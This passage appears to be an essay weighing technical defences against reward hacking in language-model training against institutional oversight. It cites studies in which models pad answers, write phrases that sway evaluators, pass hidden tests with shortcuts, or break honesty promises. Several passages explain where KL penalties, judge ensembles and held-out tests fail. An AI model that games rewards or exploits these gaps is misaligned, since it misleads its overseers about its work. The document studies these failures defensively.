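A reference policy and a technical authority can both keep a standard fixed while practice changes. But an authority can refuse a request however much time it would save, whereas the KL penalty allows a departure from the reference policy if the reward is high enough. Suppose an output has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy, and the proxy reward overrates it. The best policy will produce it at least half the time once its reward exceeds that of every other output by β ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8β. With β at 0.1, an error that puts it 1.4 points ahead is enough, and halving β halves the lead required. The penalty rules out an output completely only when the reference policy gives it a probability of exactly zero, which language models almost never do.

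The penalty also depends on how far the model moves from the reference, rather than on how much harm the change does. If a model switches to a date format that the reference used 1 percent of the time, the KL divergence rises by 4.6. If the model instead starts giving dangerous advice once in 1,000 answers, up from once in a million, the divergence rises by only about 0.006. The penalty for the date format is nearly 800 times as large.

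Keeping a model close to its reference may not reduce reward hacking. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on a fixed dataset, which keeps the model close in this way, can increase reward hacking when the model later learns from its own new outputs. This happened when those outputs were unlike the reward model's training data.

A reference policy preserves its own faults, and a written requirement can be faulty too. But engineers can look up why a requirement exists, at least in organizations like Naval Reactors that record their reasons. A reference policy is a saved model, which contains no such record, so a developer can't easily tell which of its behaviors are worth keeping.

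The training team usually chooses β and is also responsible for improving the score. The Navy's submarine program gives the comparable responsibilities to different offices.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes an experimental agent that can reject an experience before learning from it. When a reward differs sharply from what the agent predicted, the algorithm forecasts how several updates would change the policy, then scores the result using the agent's current estimates. Forecasting only one update did not reliably prevent reward hacking, presumably because one update changes the policy so little. Rejecting every surprising reward didn't work well either, because some surprises were useful. However, the agent's estimates can change, so the standard for rejecting an experience can shift in a way that a written requirement does not.

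*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets training change a model only in directions found in clean runs. This delayed the model's use of shortcuts in mathematics. Such a delay gives developers who are looking for a problem more time to notice it.

### Several reward models as dissenters

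Developers can score each output with several reward models and treat disagreement as a warning. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a method that reduces the reward where the models disagree or where human raters disagreed. This avoids two weaknesses of dissent channels, where people may stay silent or be punished for unpopular views.

Someone still has to decide how much a single low score counts. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the common rules are limits or approximations of one formula, written here with *c* for its constant:

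combined reward = −*c* ln[average of exp(−*r*/*c*)]

The formula gives the average of the scores *r* when *c* is very large and the lowest score when *c* is close to zero, so that a low score from any one reward model is enough to make the result low. Suppose three models give an answer 3 points and a fourth gives it −1. The average is 2, and the formula gives 1.84 with *c* = 10, 0.33 with *c* = 1 and −0.86 with *c* = 0.1.

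*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that cautious rules of this kind reduced overoptimization during reinforcement learning, but that eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

Using several reward models is no longer like having dissenters when all the models make the same mistake. If every model overrates flattering answers by 2 points, the scores are the same as they would be if flattering answers really were 2 points better, so nobody can distinguish the two cases from the scores alone. Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved the general case in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*.

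They also calculated that a panel of *J* judges, whose errors are equal in size and have an average correlation of ρ, is as good as *J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)ρ) independent judges. In one of their tests, four judges were as good as about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be only as good as 1.8 independent ones.

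In another test, judges chose from 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school math problems. For 44 of the problems, at least one of the answers was correct. Averaging five judges led to a correct choice on 12 problems, and the best single judge chose correctly on 9, a difference that could be due to chance. The five together did slightly better than single judges in general and overstated the quality of their choices much less.

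Training puts more pressure on a panel than choosing among 32 answers does. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on similar problems, with a reward based on how likely an evaluator was to answer yes when asked whether each solution was correct. When the model evaluated itself, its accuracy rose from about 30 percent to more than 90, then collapsed as the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

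Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four different models. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again late in training, because the model had found bad arguments that most of the evaluators accepted.

More varied judges help somewhat. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that groups of reward models did better when their members had differed since pretraining, the first stage of learning, than when they differed only in the final stage, but even the more varied groups shared some errors. Organizations have a similar reason to include reviewers who learned the job elsewhere.

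A human dissenter can also explain their objection. Leon Ray could tell NASA which joint worried him and why, whereas a gap between two scores is only a sign that something may be wrong.

### Held-out tests and rollback

Developers can re-baseline a model by testing it on problems held out of training. They save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and return to an earlier one if the test score falls. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model learned to write programs that software could prove correct. Its score on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581 at step 430. After that, it kept improving on the training problems but not on the held-out ones, which was a good reason to keep the earlier checkpoint.

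A detector can also signal when to stop training. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping at the first signs of reward hacking gave better results than a KL penalty.

Testing a model on new problems is not enough if developers score its answers with the same flawed checker. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model trained against a flawed automatic checker learned to pad its answers. On 96 held-out tasks, it scored 0.940 with the checker, while its score on an exact measure of quality had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact measure instead raised quality to 0.871.

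Hidden tests may also have the same gaps as the visible ones. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and hid up to 10 tests for each. On three of the 145 clearly specified problems, Anthropic's Claude Code passed every visible and hidden test with a shortcut that did not solve the problem in general. The hidden tests caught cruder cheating, such as writing the expected answers into the program, but they also failed a few solutions that did not cheat. Language models that read the code were better at finding shortcuts than the hidden tests were.

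Repeatedly using a test to choose checkpoints makes the test less reliable. Suppose 50 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 70 percent, and a developer tests each on 100 problems. Each score will typically be off by 4 or 5 points, so the best of 50 independent scores would be about 80 percent. Checkpoints from one run make similar mistakes, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

A sealed test avoids the problem. *RLiD* (2026) describes a set of 1,024 puzzles whose results never influenced the choice of model or method, with digital fingerprints to confirm that the files had not changed. But developers cannot use such a test to decide on a rollback and still keep it sealed. Once they act on the result, they need a new sealed set.

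Rollback also leaves the faulty reward in place. Rentschler and Roberts noted that stopping early avoided the collapse without fixing the evaluator's weakness, so another run could collapse the same way. Similarly, NASA repaired the shuttle's tiles after each flight but did not fix the foam that damaged them.

### Fresh labels

Developers can correct the reward itself by asking people to compare outputs from the latest model and retraining the reward model on their answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this, using a large reward model in place of people. The smaller reward models they retrained became more accurate, though the gains had begun to level off after three rounds. Retraining on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the newest.

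Restarting each round of training from the original model was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round could not recover once they had learned to exploit the reward, even with fresh labels, and their average true score did not rise above zero in the last two rounds.

This favors going back to the original, although a restart also discards useful learning. It seems to conflict with the findings of Ackermann and colleagues, who found that resetting the reference helped even though the policies continued from where they were. Their policies may not yet have gone badly wrong when they reset it.

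A little reliable information can be very effective. When Rentschler and Roberts showed their evaluator the correct answer to 1 percent of the training problems, accuracy slipped only slightly during long training. With 10 percent, accuracy stayed stable.

The reward-repair method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues matched or beat the alternatives, including tying the policy to a reference, even when its own reference policy was randomly initialized. In an insulin-dosing simulation, however, training longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse.

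Fresh labels work as re-baselining only if the labelers' standard has not changed. People who have read thousands of padded answers may come to see padding as normal, and experiments with simulated labelers can't show whether that happens. A company could check by mixing in answers that people judged before training began.

### Judges outside the training team

Judges that play no part in training are a rough counterpart to an external board. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a training judge's scores with the unanimous verdicts of three leading models from different companies, and uses the gap to measure reward hacking. Because all the judges apply the same rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, the outside judges can reveal that the training judge misapplied the rubric, but not that the rubric was wrong. BP's safety monitor had a similar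 limit, because his mandate covered refineries but not drilling.

Outside judges may also disagree with each other. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families and found that the judges' rankings correlated at 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If no answer key exists, the choice of judge could determine the verdict.

A single score may not show why a model behaves well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers took an early and a late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3 and trained them further on documents about what graders reward. The late checkpoint broke an explicit promise of honesty in 87 percent of cases when the documents taught that graders reward finishing the task, and in 9 percent when they taught that graders reward honesty. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often than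 it had before the further training, whichever set of documents was used.

This comparison required two internal checkpoints and the ability to train them further, so an evaluator who can only question a finished model could not have made it. The human evaluators now working inside AI companies are closer to an external board than any judge model is, because they can ask for more access and object publicly, while a judge model only produces a score that the training team can ignore.

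### Two ways to read the comparison

These checks may do part of an institution's job. In both settings, it helps to measure from a fixed point and to use judges who make different mistakes. Automatic checks can also run thousands of times without fatigue or fear of reprisal. They can prevent real failures: the KL penalty kept an arithmetic model from collapsing. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training language models is robust to errors in the reward, so modest checks would be enough for many tasks.

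The other reading is that the checks are statistical constraints that still need an institution around them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats reward hacking as a problem of making decisions with a model whose assumptions are wrong. That description includes no one who accepts a risk, defends the decision in public or teaches it to newcomers, as NASA's engineers and managers did. Better data can correct a reward model, but NASA accepted the risk from its O-rings even though it already had the data on them.

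Checks within a training run also miss drift between runs. Suppose a team misses its target and lowers the penalty coefficient β from 0.1 to 0.08 for the next model. If it makes four more cuts of 20 percent, β will be about 0.033, a third of the original. Each change looks like ordinary tuning, and the penalty works as designed in every run. To notice the total change, someone has to keep the original value and ask why it changed. Similarly, when a team retires an inconvenient test, someone has to keep a record of the test and ask why it was retired.

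Both readings can be true if the checks limit drift within a training run and an institution keeps the checks themselves from drifting. The case that an institution is needed is still indirect, because none of these experiments varied who controlled the settings.

### An experiment to separate them

Researchers could test this by having teams train small models over six rounds, with a bonus for a high proxy reward at each deadline. The reward would have a known flaw, and the organizers would keep an exact measure of quality to themselves. They would assign each team at random to one of four conditions:

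- no checks
- a KL penalty and a held-out test, both of which the team can adjust
- the same checks, but a reviewer with no stake in the bonus must approve any change
- a reviewer who can reject a model, but no automatic checks

If the checks are enough by themselves, teams that control their own settings should do about as well as teams that need approval, including in the last round. If the checks need an institution behind them, the teams that control their own settings should start well, loosen those settings after missed targets, and end up closer to the teams with no checks. The teams with only a reviewer would show how much a reviewer can do without the measurements.

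The experiment would need to be fairly large. If 40 percent of the teams that control their own settings end up with a model that hacks the reward, compared with 15 percent of those that need approval, researchers would need about 50 teams in each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A bonus is also a weak substitute for commercial pressure.

AI companies could look for the same pattern in their own records by listing every change to β, the held-out tests and the rules for stopping a run, then checking whether the changes tend to loosen the checks after a missed target. Missing a target would put real pressure on a company to loosen them, but such a study could not prove that this pressure caused the changes.
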